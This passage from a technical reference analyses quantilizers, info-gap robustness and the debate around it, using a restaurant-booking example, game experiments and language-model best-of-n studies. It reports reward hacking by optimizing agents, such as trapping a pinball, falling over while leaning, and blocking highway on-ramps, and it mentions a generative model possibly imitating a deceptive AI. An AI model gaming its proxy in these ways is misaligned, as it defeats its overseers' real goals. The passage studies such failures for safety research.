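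The most robust q can differ from the one with the best true result. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which also assumes evenly spread proxy scores, defines a "hacking threshold" as the strength of selection beyond which the true reward stops improving. The threshold depends on the actual errors. If hidden costs average 2 points and all fall on the top 1 percent of bookings, the true result in the running example peaks at q = 0.2. If there are no hidden costs, it keeps improving as q shrinks. In both cases, the most robust q for a requirement of 60 is 0.4.

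### Hoping for a windfall

Suppose the agency needs 60 but hopes for 95. We must now allow for hidden benefits, so let S(h) contain every pattern of errors, good or bad, whose average absolute size under the demonstrator is at most h. Using absolute sizes keeps good and bad errors from canceling out.

The robustness figures stay the same, because the worst pattern still consists entirely of costs. The best pattern consists entirely of benefits, all on actions the agent favors, and adds h/q to the estimated result. Therefore

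opportuneness = q × (r_w − M(q))

or zero if the estimate already reaches the windfall, as in Ben-Haim's definition. For a windfall of 95, opportuneness is 45 for copying, 21 at q = 0.7, 6 at q = 0.4 and 0 at q = 0.1. A copy could average 95 only if the ratings understated her bookings by 45 points on average. At q = 0.4, an average error of 6 points would be enough if it all fell on the bookings that the agent keeps.

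Ben-Haim calls robustness and opportuneness *sympathetic* when the same change improves both, and *antagonistic* when improving one worsens the other. Moving from plain copying to copying only the top 40 percent raises robustness from 0 to 8 and improves opportuneness from 45 to 6. Going from 40 percent to 10 percent improves opportuneness from 6 to 0 but cuts robustness from 8 to 3.5. Below 10 percent, opportuneness cannot improve further and robustness keeps falling, so neither aim justifies being more selective.

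Ben-Haim expects such a mixture in most problems because the two functions rarely have their best values at the same design. The calculation doesn't settle how to trade robustness against opportuneness between q = 0.4 and q = 0.1, but it does show how much of one is lost by improving the other. Robustness changes slowly near its peak, so setting q slightly below 0.4 reduces it only a little. At q = 0.25, robustness is still 6.9 and opportuneness has already improved to 1.9. An agency that cares at all about the windfall may well prefer that setting.

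### What determines the answer

In the running example, the share of bookings that score above the requirement is 1 − r_c/100, so the most robust q is also 1 − r_c/100.

| Requirement | Most robust q | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 24.5 |
| 60 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Exact copying is the most robust choice only when the required average is no higher than the demonstrator's worst score. An agency that loses money when its average score falls below 80 should copy the top fifth of the demonstrator's behavior. The top 40 percent also averages 80, but any hidden cost would then cause a loss.

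The size of the hidden cost does not affect the stopping point. Suppose the agency learns that hidden costs average at least 3 points, but not which bookings cause them. At a requirement of 60, the room for further error shrinks from 8 to 5 at q = 0.4, and from 3.5 to 0.5 at both 0.7 and 0.1. Every setting with any room loses the same 3 points, so 0.4 remains the best. If the agency could put an upper limit on k, it could instead choose the q with the best guaranteed result, following Wald's maximin rule.

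This independence is convenient when nobody knows k, but it also means that the method recommends a q even when no q is safe enough. For a requirement of 99, it recommends the top hundredth, where the agent could fail if one in a thousand of the demonstrator's bookings had a hidden loss of just over 5 points. The agency can see from the robustness figure, but not from the recommended q, that this requirement leaves almost no room for error.

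The stopping point does well on the second of the three tests at the start of this reference. If the agency scores dinners out of 10, the requirement of 60 becomes 6 and the agent still copies the top 40 percent. If the agency first discards the worse half of the record, the agent still copies every booking above 60, although these are the top 80 percent of what remains.

The result on the third test is mixed. While the assumptions hold, the setting of 0.4 for a requirement of 60 follows from arithmetic, so evidence cannot show that it is wrong. But evidence that hidden costs average more than 8 would show that a robustness of 8 is too little.

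The first test depends entirely on the requirement. Ben-Haim calls it a "free parameter" and says that robustness therefore does not determine what a decision maker will do. For a quantilizer, setting the requirement and setting q are the same choice, because the manager can use the record of scores to calculate an exact q from the requirement, or the requirement for which a given q is most robust. Here, requiring 60 is the same as telling the agent to copy the top 40 percent. That limit is justified if the agency's accounts show that the agency needs 60. But if the manager chose 60 because it felt prudent, the limit is also her choice, and the calculation has only converted it into a percentage.

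## Checking what is assumed about hidden costs

The advice to copy the top 40 percent assumes that the ratings leave out costs but no benefits. If they also leave out benefits, the same requirement can lead to a different q, or there may be no q that leaves any room for error. Carey compared three assumptions about hidden effects and proved which strategy has the best guarantee under each.

### How the best strategy changes

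The three restaurants from the worked example show why the answers differ. The trattoria scores 90 and gets 20 percent of the woman's bookings, the grill scores 70 and gets 30 percent, and the bistro scores 40 and gets 50 percent, so her choices average 59. Suppose that hidden costs, minus any hidden benefits, average at most 6 points under her choices. The table, calculated for this reference, gives the lowest expected true result for each of three agents: one that copies her, a quantilizer at q = 0.5 that drops the bistro, and an optimizer that always books the trattoria.

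| Assumption about each dinner | Copying | Quantilizer | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden benefits | 53 | 66 | 60 |
| Hidden benefits of at most 10 | 53 | 56 | 20 |
| Hidden benefits of at most 20 | 53 | 46 | −20 |
| Hidden costs of at most 20, any benefits | 53 | 58 | 70 |
| Hidden costs of at most 50, any benefits | 53 | 28 | 40 |
| No limit on either | 53 | none | none |

If there are no hidden benefits, the quantilizer does best. In the worst case, each trattoria dinner has a hidden cost of 30 points. The woman books the trattoria one night in five, so she loses an average of 6 points a night. The quantilizer books it twice as often and loses 12, while the optimizer books it every night and loses 30.

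Carey extended this guarantee to cases where an action can hide a benefit of up to b points:

guaranteed result = M(q) − k/q − b × (1 − q)/q

The last term accounts for benefits that mask costs, which the basic guarantee assumes does not happen. If every bistro dinner has a hidden benefit of 10 points, dinners at the other two restaurants can have hidden costs averaging 22 points while the woman's average hidden cost stays at 6. In this example, copying has the best guarantee once b exceeds 13.

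Now suppose that hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't. A large enough benefit at the bistro could offset the largest permitted cost at both other restaurants, so the woman's average no longer protects an agent that stops booking the bistro. Such an agent might incur the largest cost every night, so it may as well book the restaurant with the highest score. Optimizing then guarantees 90 minus the largest cost, which beats copying if that cost is below 37 points. The quantilizer is never the best choice. The proof of Carey's theorem shows only that no strategy can beat the better of the two guarantees, although the theorem is worded as if none could beat either.

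If hidden costs and benefits have no limit, only copying guarantees a limit on the loss. Suppose that each trattoria dinner has a hidden cost of 5,000 points and each bistro dinner a hidden benefit of 2,000, and that these cancel out in the woman's average. An agent that moves one night in a hundred from the bistro to the trattoria loses an average of 70 points a night. Multiplying both hidden effects by a thousand raises that loss to 70,000, and because the effects have no limit, even a tiny departure could lead to a loss of any size.

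### What hidden benefits do to the stopping point

Solving Carey's extended guarantee for k gives a new robustness formula, derived for this reference:

robustness = q × (M(q) − r_c) − (1 − q) × b

In the running example, with a requirement of 60, raising b to 10 moves the most robust q from 0.4 to 0.5 and lowers its robustness from 8 to 2.5. The agent then keeps every booking that scores above 50, because a booking rated 50 could really be worth 60. If b is more than about 15, no setting has any robustness. With a requirement of 30, exact copying becomes the most robust choice once b reaches 30.

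The earlier answer of 0.4 therefore also assumed that b = 0, which needs its own justification. Scores make this assumption easy to miss because people usually look for hidden harm in the actions an agent will take more often, and overlook hidden benefits in the actions it will stop taking, where they matter most. For example, the woman may book the dull bistro before early flights so that her clients get some sleep.

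### Narrow tasks and open-ended ones

Assuming that b is small is most reasonable for a narrow task with a short horizon. If the agent only chooses tonight's restaurant and the rating covers most of what can go well, it is hard to imagine a very large unrecorded benefit but easy to imagine food poisoning. A quantilizer is useful here if the agency needs only a modest improvement and the woman's instructions and behavior together cover everything important. Scores must also rise enough with selection to outweigh the extra hidden cost.

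A limit on costs with no limit on benefits may suit a search in which failures do little harm, such as ranking chemical compounds for a routine laboratory test. If a bad compound can at worst waste an afternoon, testing the highest-scoring one makes sense. But the limit has to cover everything that could go wrong, including the possibility that a compound poisons the technician.

An agent that runs the whole agency for ten years is different because its choices affect who meets whom, which restaurants survive and what clients tell their friends. These effects can be very good or very bad, and it is hard to defend a limit in either direction. Of the strategies Carey considers, only copying then has a guarantee, and even that requires a limit on the demonstrator's average harm.

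### Other ways to limit the errors

The result for open-ended tasks is bleak because the analysis limits only the *net* average, in which benefits can offset costs of any size. The windfall calculation in the worked example limited the average absolute size of the errors instead, and the quantilizer kept its robustness of 8 even though the errors could be in either direction.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit the average squared error under the base distribution. This leads to a bound much like the earlier one based on chi-squared divergence, and they prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Their method selects each response with probability proportional to its base probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold.

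For this reference, we calculated how this limit affects the running example. With a requirement of 60, the most robust agent still ignores every booking rated below 60, but it favors a booking rated 100 over one rated 70 by four to one. It makes the best bookings five times as often as the demonstrator does, compared with 2.5 times for the quantilizer at q = 0.4. The scores and the requirement are the same for both agents, so the difference comes only from how we measure how wrong the scores might be.

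This agent can withstand errors with a root-mean-square size of 14.6 points. That figure isn't comparable with the quantilizer's 8, because squaring gives rare, large errors much more weight. The billion-point disaster alone has a root-mean-square size of about 31,600 points, so someone who fears rare disasters gains little from this version of the guarantee.

Kwa and colleagues instead make assumptions about probabilities. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they extended their results on heavy and light tails from KL penalties to an agent similar to a quantilizer. This agent picks at random among all actions that score above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of its actions back to that of the base distribution. These results are useful when the tails are known, but under deep uncertainty the tails may be the least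 certain part of the problem.

### Three games

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on three video games with altered scores. The agent received a proxy score in each game, but Carey judged its performance by a different true objective.

| Game | Recorded attempts | Proxy score | True objective | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
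| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Human players made all of the recorded attempts. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. The comparison also included a network trained on all the attempts and a reinforcement-learning agent trained only to raise the proxy score.

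The optimizers got high proxy scores but poor true results in all three games, and the quantilizers beat them every time. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better than plain copying, but those with larger q were not much better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but it outperformed copying only in Hopper.

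This is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from the theory. Video Pinball was the only one of the three in which the proxy left out costs but no benefits, so the quantilizer's guarantee applied only there. But the guarantee limits how badly a quantilizer can do, and doesn't ensure that it beats a copy. In the restaurant example, copying has the better guarantee once k exceeds 19, even with no hidden benefits.

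Carey also points out that the agents had only a sample of the demonstrator's behavior and learned it imperfectly. The top 1 percent of the 380 pinball games is about four games, while the top 1 percent of the Hopper attempts is about 38. Ranking pinball games by final score may also select players who were lucky, and a network cannot learn luck. Consistent with this explanation, proxy scores rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. The pinball quantilizers may have failed regardless of hidden costs, because selecting better games did not reliably produce better play.

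In Mountain Car, selection did raise the proxy score, so the problem may have been a hidden benefit. The proxy gives no credit for finishing, and a player who finishes quickly spends little time far to the right. In Hopper, human attempts that leaned forward also tended to move well, so the top-ranked attempts were also better by the true objective. The quantilizer therefore did well there without a guarantee, which suggests that how well the proxy tracked the true objective within the demonstrations mattered more here than whether the hidden effects were costs or benefits.

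### Earlier and later tests

A simpler trial had given a more favorable result. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), agents moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent got a high displayed reward but a low true reward. A quantilizing agent got a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, because it often settled on a good tile. Its results also varied much more, as expected when an agent chooses at random among attractive options and one of them is worthless.

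Later trials mostly tested relatives of the quantilizer. Huang and colleagues compared their more cautious method with best-of-n on school mathematics problems, using a small language model as the base and several reward models as proxies. With the weakest proxy, picking the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers cut accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the base model, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest proxy, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the cautious method by 12.4 percent. Limiting departure from the base model therefore helped when the proxy was poor and made little difference when it was good. However, the researchers used the best-performing level of caution, and many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant.

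*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* shows that, under its assumptions, as n grows, the true result of best-of-n either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In the last case, moderate selection can do worse than either copying or strong selection, so a compromise between the two isn't always cautious.

In one of the paper's experiments, the proxy was inaccurate only for the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. A softer version of best-of-n, which sometimes picks a response other than the top-scoring one, still beat the ordinary version by about 10 percent once each had around 50 responses to choose from. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, copying the base model worked best.

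Laidlaw and colleagues found that unrestrained optimization did worse than the base behavior in all five of their environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short commutes. The optimizer blocked highway on-ramps, which let traffic already on the highway move freely. Its true score was −57.4 thousand, against −2.3 thousand for the base behavior and −1.2 thousand for an agent with a chi-squared penalty on the situations it reached. These results support limiting departure in general, but they don't settle whether a quantilizer would beat a good copy, the comparison where Carey's results were weakest.

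### Selecting from a generative model

A quantilizer for open-ended work would probably select from a *generative model*, such as a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains why selecting from such a model might add danger as fast as it adds power. A designer could ask the model to write as a good and extremely capable biologist, then sample many answers and keep the best. Stronger selection finds more capable imaginary biologists, but they are less like anyone in the training data. One of them may invent something useful with terrible side effects, or the model may be imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a good biologist.

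The gain also takes a lot of compute, because each halving of q doubles the number of draws and adds only one bit of selection. According to the post, a larger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive.

Choosing a prompt can involve more selection than the designer realizes. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) treats a language model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would write the given prompt. If that probability is one in a million, the guarantee allows hidden costs to grow by a factor of a million, even before anyone ranks the answers.

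One commenter on the post replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that search for high scores without imitating anyone, not safer than the model they select from. Carey's games support that comparison, since the quantilizers beat the optimizers in all three. The commenter also thinks that unsafe training data is a bigger problem than selection, and suggests training a second model on the selected answers so that each answer takes less computing. That would leave the departure from the original model unchanged.

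Carey's theorem requires a limit on the average hidden cost under the base distribution and a limit on hidden benefits. Another commenter objects that the guarantee disappears unless every action's hidden cost has an upper limit. The theorem doesn't require that, but the objection still matters because someone has to justify the limit on the average. For a model trained on the internet, that may be no easier than justifying a limit for every action.

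Another proposal is to feed the model's better answers back into its training, so that its baseline for ordinary work gradually improves. The post's author replies that a smooth path could lead from an average person to a very dangerous system. The arithmetic supports this worry, because rounds of selection that each look mild add up. If the ranking stays the same, keeping the better half five times in a row selects the top 1/32 of the original behavior.

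As the worked example showed, the objection is strongest when q is very small. But even a large q is reassuring only if people trust the base behavior, and a prompt that asks for superhuman biology already calls for behavior outside what they trust.

### Checks a practitioner can run

Some of these assumptions can be examined before an agent acts:

1. List the actions the agent will stop taking, and ask the demonstrator why she takes them. If she names a benefit that the score misses, either add it to the score or estimate b and recalculate q.
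2. For a sample of demonstrations, measure the true result and plot it against the proxy score. Demonstrations with low scores and good results are evidence of hidden benefits. A weak correlation means that selection has little to offer.
3. Compare the trained agent's average proxy score with M(q), which needs no knowledge of hidden costs. In Video Pinball, the lack of a clear trend was a warning that training had not reproduced the selected behavior.
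4. Test an exact copy alongside the selective agent. Beating an optimizer that games its score is too easy a test.
5. Examine the highest proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues used plots that compare the scores with a bell curve and an exponential curve, and the *Hill estimator*, which measures how slowly the extreme values thin out. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though exceptions are possible.
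6. Measure selection over whole plans. As a contributor to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* observes, a hundred actions at the 99th percentile do not make a plan at the 99th percentile.
7. Work out which hidden costs would hurt the agent most. Liu and colleagues have a version of their method for cases where the true objective is a weighted sum of known features, and it reports the worst weights consistent with the assumed correlation. If those weights describe something the agency could plausibly care about, such as clients' sleep before a flight, the designers have found a specific reason to stay closer to the demonstrations.

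## Testing the answer against info-gap theory's critics

The advice to copy the top 40 percent comes from info-gap theory, which has determined critics. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against it for years and calls it a "voodoo" decision theory. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, calls that discussion tendentious. McCarthy's view in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions* (2014) is useful because he published four papers that used the theory and later came to agree with its critics. He suspects that Sniedovich's language and mathematics have kept many ecologists from recognizing a good case.

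### The proof that robustness is a form of maximin

Wald's maximin rule judges each option by its worst outcome and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proved that robust satisficing is an instance of this rule. In this report's notation, his construction goes as follows:

1. The chooser picks an option x and also stakes a horizon of uncertainty, h, on it.
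2. The uncertain quantity v can then take any value in S(h), the set of values within h of the estimate.
3. The payoff is h if the result R(x, v) meets the requirement r_c, and zero if it doesn't.
4. The maximin rule judges each pair of x and h by its lowest payoff and picks the pair whose lowest payoff is highest.

A larger stake h gives a higher payoff, but only if the option meets the requirement at more values of v. The lowest payoff is h if the option meets the requirement at every value in S(h), and zero otherwise. The best stake on an option is therefore its robustness, and the best pair contains the most robust option. The table, calculated for this reference, applies the construction to the running example with a requirement of 60.

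| q | Horizon staked | Worst true result | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 67.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 60 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 60 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 15 | 0 |

According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim denied that info-gap theory was maximin because its horizon has no upper limit, so there is no worst case. The construction avoids this difficulty because each stake has its own set with a worst case.

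In the running example, a maximin agent can make the same choice as the robust satisficer even if its payoff is points rather than the horizon, which may look like a contrived payoff because the travel agency doesn't want horizons. Suppose the maximin agent is told that hidden costs average at most 8 points under the demonstrator. It maximizes the guaranteed result, 100 − 50q − 8/q, which peaks at 60 when q = 0.4. A robust satisficer required to get at least 60 points also picks q = 0.4, where it can withstand an average hidden cost of up to 8 points.

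The match holds for other numbers too. Given a limit of k, up to 50 points, the maximin agent picks q = √(k/50) and is guaranteed 100 − 100q. A limit of 2 gives q = 0.2 and a guarantee of 80, and a limit of 24.5 gives q = 0.7 and a guarantee of 30. A robust satisficer that requires 80 or 30 picks the same values of q.

### How general the agreement is

Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, proved a general result of this kind without changing the payoff. For each horizon, they find the smallest worst-case expected loss among the options. If the acceptable loss equals that minimum, and the minimum rises as soon as the horizon is extended, the info-gap and maximin rules pick the same options. The result also covers uncertainty sets that contain probability distributions instead of single values.

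Troffaes and Gosling give two examples of what happens when a condition fails. In one, the worst-case losses of two options jump at a horizon of 1, from 1 to above 4 for the first and from 2 to above 5 for the second. If the acceptable loss is 3, both have a robustness of 1, so info-gap theory ranks them equally even though the first always has the smaller worst-case loss. In the other example, neither option loses anything up to a horizon of 1, but one stays free of losses up to 2. The maximin rule at a horizon of 1 ranks them equally, while info-gap theory favors the one that stays free of losses longer. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would prefer maximin's ranking in the first example and info-gap theory's in the second. The running example has no jumps or flat stretches, because its best guarantee falls steadily as hidden costs grow.

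Their main application is deciding how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250. Testing m animals costs 1,000 × (m − 1)². A herd that passes inspection with a diseased animal in it costs 10 million, and killing a herd after a positive test costs 100,000. The tests are nearly perfect, but nobody knows the probability that an animal is infected, so the uncertainty set runs from zero to h.

| Largest acceptable expected loss | Most robust number of tests | Infections withstood per 100,000 animals |
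|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 21 |
| 1 million | 4 | 43 |
| 2 million | 6 | 91 |
| 3 million | 10 | 148 |
| 4 million | 13 | 216 |

An official who accepts larger losses should test more animals, because accepting larger losses allows the official to prepare for higher infection rates. For comparison, Troffaes and Gosling did a probabilistic analysis with an average of 160 infections per 100,000. It also recommended ten tests, with an expected loss of about 3 million. The agreement does not surprise them, since the two analyses assumed similar amounts of uncertainty.

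They also tried a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if some other option has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. The remaining options are called *maximal*. If there may be up to 148 infections per 100,000, any number of tests from one to ten is maximal, and the info-gap answer of ten is the most cautious of them. Troffaes and Gosling proved that, under mild conditions, every info-gap choice is maximal.

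Suppose that hidden costs in the running example average between 0 and 8 points and that there are no hidden benefits. A calculation for this reference shows that q = 0.4 then beats every larger q, whichever bookings carry the costs, so the permissive rule excludes those larger settings as departing too little from demonstrated behavior. It excludes no setting below 0.4, because the ratings might leave nothing out, in which case more selective agents do better. The rule therefore sets no upper limit on departure, and the only reason to stop at 0.4 is the decision to guard against the worst pattern of costs.

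### What the equivalence refutes

The proof refutes the claim, which Sniedovich quotes from Ben-Haim's 2006 book, that info-gap theory is "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (Sniedovich, 2010) adds that the robustness formula is equivalent to the *radius of stability*, a measure of how far a system's settings can move from their normal values, in any direction, before the system becomes unstable. *Response to Burgman and Regan* (Sniedovich, 2014) dates that concept to about 1960 and concludes that info-gap theory did not fill a gap in existing theory.

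The formula's origin doesn't affect whether 0.4 is a good setting, but its connection with maximin matters because info-gap theory shares maximin's pessimism. Sniedovich observes that writers on worst-case methods often warn about overcautious answers, but he finds no such warnings in the info-gap literature. In the running example, the figure of 8 assumes that every hidden cost falls on bookings the agent keeps. If the costs were spread evenly over all bookings, selection would not increase them. The agent could then withstand an average of 20 points at q = 0.4 and 35 at q = 0.1, so preferring 0.4 to 0.1 would be wrong.

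Ben-Haim's main defense is that info-gap theory, unlike maximin, doesn't require the user to identify a meaningful worst case. In his example, a new species enters an ecosystem, and scientists have models but can't responsibly put a limit on the models' errors. They could assume the worst event that the laws of science allow, but he warns that the resulting advice may be uselessly cautious.

The travel agency could easily make this mistake. If the manager doesn't know k and enters a very high limit to be safe, the maximin agent becomes less selective. At any limit of 50 or more, it copies the demonstrator exactly and averages 50 at best, but the agency needs 60. The manager may well know what the agency needs to survive but not how much its ratings leave out. If so, info-gap theory lets her start from what the agency needs.

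The two rules can also disagree when the manager has both numbers. Suppose she needs 60 and expects hidden costs to average at most 2. Maximin picks q = 0.2, which guarantees 80 if she is right. Robust satisficing picks q = 0.4, which guarantees only 75 but keeps the result at 60 or above until costs average 8, compared with 6 for q = 0.2. She has little reason to give up those 5 points if she trusts her limit, but the extra room for error is probably worth more if she made the limit up.

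Other defenders stress the whole robustness curve. Wintle and colleagues, whom Sniedovich quotes in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), say that info-gap theory "generalizes the maximin strategy" by finding worst cases at increasing horizons. The curve shows how the guaranteed result declines as the assumed error grows. Troffaes and Gosling also recommend such curves to help people think about the trade-off between uncertainty and cost.

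A manager certainly learns more from the curve than from one setting of q, but repeated maximin calculations would give her the same curve.

### The objection that the analysis is local

The robustness calculation works outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so it ignores how an option performs farther out. Suppose, in an example made up for this reference, that an unknown quantity lies somewhere between −100 and 100, and that the best estimate is 0. Option A succeeds only if the true value is within 1 of the estimate. Option B succeeds everywhere except between 0.90 and 0.95. Option A has a robustness of 1 and option B has a robustness of 0.90, so a robust satisficer picks A, even though A fails in 99 percent of the range and B fails in only 0.025 percent.

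Sniedovich proved that the robustness figure does not depend on the size of the full range, as long as the range extends at least slightly beyond the first failure. If the quantity could lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, A would still win by 1 to 0.90. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), he compares the method to a treasure hunt across Australia that searches only the area around Brisbane because somebody guessed the treasure was there, when it could be in the Simpson Desert or Melbourne.

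Ben-Haim replies that starting from a model does not make a method local. The analyst can be confident over a wide range of errors if the robustness is large, but only near the model if it is small. On this view, nobody should be confident in option A, because its robustness is only 1 and errors could reach 100. That interpretation is fair, but it doesn't fix the ranking, which still puts A ahead of B. An analyst who can see the whole range of errors should examine how each option performs across it before choosing.

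The ecologist Mark Burgman defended a more modest use of info-gap theory, which is to check a choice already made. In comments that Sniedovich reproduces, he points out that a manager eventually has to buy the reserve or build the fence, and then wants to know how wrong the assumptions behind that choice can be. Sniedovich answers that the published studies instead use the theory to choose among options under severe uncertainty. He also argues that a poor estimate remains poor after the choice.

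Some users of info-gap theory accept the word "local". A 2013 study by Schapaugh and Tyre, *Accounting for parametric uncertainty in Markov decision processes*, listed in Technion's *Conservation* bibliography, applies the theory to policies for buying land over time. They aim to maximize "local robustness" to errors in the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, while still reaching a required expected value. Their problem resembles that of an agent that takes many steps, although their policies don't start from demonstrations.

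Option B fails in a narrow band and succeeds beyond it. This can't happen in quite the same way in the running example, because if a pattern of hidden costs makes an agent miss its requirement, doubling every cost in the pattern only makes the result worse. The estimate that the ratings leave nothing out is also at the lowest end of the range, since the analysis assumes that hidden costs can't be negative.

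Locality still matters, because the same average cost can fall on different bookings. With a requirement of 30, an agent that copies exactly and one that chooses from the top 40 percent of bookings both have a robustness of 20, since each figure depends only on the pattern of costs that is worst for that agent. Yet a calculation for this reference shows that the selective agent meets the requirement in every case where the copying agent does, and in many others. For instance, if hidden costs average 30 points and all fall on the lower-rated 60 percent of bookings, the copying agent's true result is 20, while the selective agent avoids those bookings and gets 80.

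So the objection does affect the limit on departure, and it suggests that robustness can undervalue selection. How much this matters depends on where harm is likely. If dull, low-rated dinners drive clients away, the manager should count the cases in which selection helps. If harm is concentrated among the highest-rated options, as it was when the pinball agent earned its score by trapping the ball, she should worry about something close to the least favorable pattern.

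### The estimate at the center

Sniedovich illustrates his doubts about the estimate with an investor who divides a budget between two securities. The investor needs a final value of 10 per unit and estimates that the securities will be worth 16 and 14. The uncertainty sets are circles around that pair of estimates. The most robust plan puts 60 percent of the budget into the first security and has a robustness of about 7.2. If the estimates were 14 and 16 instead, the share would be 40 percent. As long as the two estimates add up to 30, shifting one point of estimated value from one security to the other shifts a tenth of the budget in the same direction.

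He also tries estimates of 20 and 20, which give an even split and a robustness of about 14.1, and asks why anyone should prefer the answer based on 16 and 14. The investor should prefer it if the evidence favors those estimates. A more optimistic estimate always makes a plan look more robust, so the higher robustness is no reason to adopt 20 and 20.

But that reply leads to Sniedovich's dilemma, which is harder. If the evidence supports the estimate well, the uncertainty isn't severe, and if the estimate is a wild guess, it makes little sense to measure everything from it. Ben-Haim has in mind a case between these, where analysts have data and understanding but cannot say how large the errors are. The agency's ratings seem to fit that description, since the manager can learn something about the dinners from them but doesn't know how much they miss.

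As the worked example showed, an estimate of the total hidden cost does not affect the most robust setting, but an estimate of where the cost falls can change it completely. The trattoria scores 90 and the grill 70, with a requirement of 60, and the most robust agent books the trattoria on 40 percent of nights and the grill on the rest. If the agency's best guess is that each trattoria dinner has a hidden cost of 25 points, the trattoria's estimated true result is 65, and the agent still books it on 40 percent of nights. If the guess rises to 35 points, the estimate drops to 55 and the most robust agent never books the trattoria. These figures, calculated for this reference, assume that further hidden costs are the only possible errors.

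A limit based on such guesses needs the same sensitivity check as any other calculation. The manager can vary the guess over the values she considers plausible and see whether the agent's choices change. If they do, a robustness figure calculated from a single guess will make the limit look more reliable than it is.

### The shape and scale of the sets

McCarthy's example concerns how long to search a site for an invasive plant. The manager doesn't know how quickly searchers find the plant, or how much extra work will follow if they miss it. Suppose the best estimate of the extra work is 7 hours. One uncertainty set might let that figure rise by up to h hours, and another by up to h times the estimate. At h = 1, the upper limits are 8 hours and 14 hours. McCarthy calls the choice between such sets largely arbitrary, and found that the most robust length of search depended on that choice,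 on the relative scale of the two uncertainties, and on the estimates themselves.

Burgman and Regan, whom McCarthy quotes, argue that people often can't guess a probability distribution reliably. They suggest placing a horizon around a model instead and checking whether the ranking of decisions is stable. McCarthy replies that the analyst still has to choose among endless possible sets, and that an estimate plus a rule for spreading out from it is broadly what a probability distribution requires. He still considers the method useful for finding actions that withstand variation around an estimate, but objects that it doesn't solve the problem for which Ben-Haim recommends it.

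The same sensitivity affects limits on departure. The squared-error limit from Huang, Block and colleagues, for example, doubled how often the agent makes the best bookings. Scale matters too. Suppose the agency thinks hidden costs at the trattoria could be three times as large as elsewhere, perhaps because it serves raw shellfish. A calculation for this reference gives the new answer for a requirement of 60:

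| | Equal scales | Trattoria three times as uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nights at the trattoria | 40% | 18% |
| Nights at the grill | 60% | 82% |
| Maximum likelihood ratio | 2 | 2.7 |
| Robustness | 9 | 5 |

The agent still drops the bistro and keeps both of the other restaurants, because both score above the requirement. No change of scale affects which restaurants it keeps, but the proportions do change. The extra caution about shellfish moves the agent further from the demonstrations, as measured by the maximum likelihood ratio. A manager who had capped the ratio at 2.5 would have ruled out the agent that is most robust under her own beliefs.

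The objection succeeds here. People who set a limit on departure can't justify the scales by saying they know nothing about the errors, because equal scales are also a choice. The shellfish is at least a reason someone could check.

### Plausibility brought in from outside

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed how ecologists use the theory. Besides the problems of estimates, locality and arbitrary error models, they object to "the ad hoc introduction of notions of plausibility". Info-gap theory doesn't specify which errors are likely, but a robustness of 8 is reassuring only if someone judges that hidden costs couldn't plausibly average more than 8. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Hayes and colleagues call such judgments incompatible with the theory's core premise and say that conclusions drawn from them have no logical foundation.

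Ben-Haim acknowledges that the analyst has to judge whether a robustness is large, and compares this to the other judgments that risk analysts make. The reply is reasonable as a description of practice, and the judgment can be easier than finding a worst case. The manager only has to decide whether the highest possible hidden cost is above or below 8, not give its exact value. But the reply doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency. An analyst who turns to info-gap theory because nobody can say how large the errors are can't then dismiss large errors as implausible without giving a reason.

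This objection is central to deciding where an agent should stop departing from demonstrations. The most robust setting of q leaves the most room for error, but a stopping point is supposed to tell the agency how far its agent may go. With a requirement of 60, that limit depends on the largest average hidden cost the manager considers believable. The table was calculated for this reference.

| Largest believable average hidden cost | Settings of q that guarantee 60 |
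|---|---|
| 0 | Anything up to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
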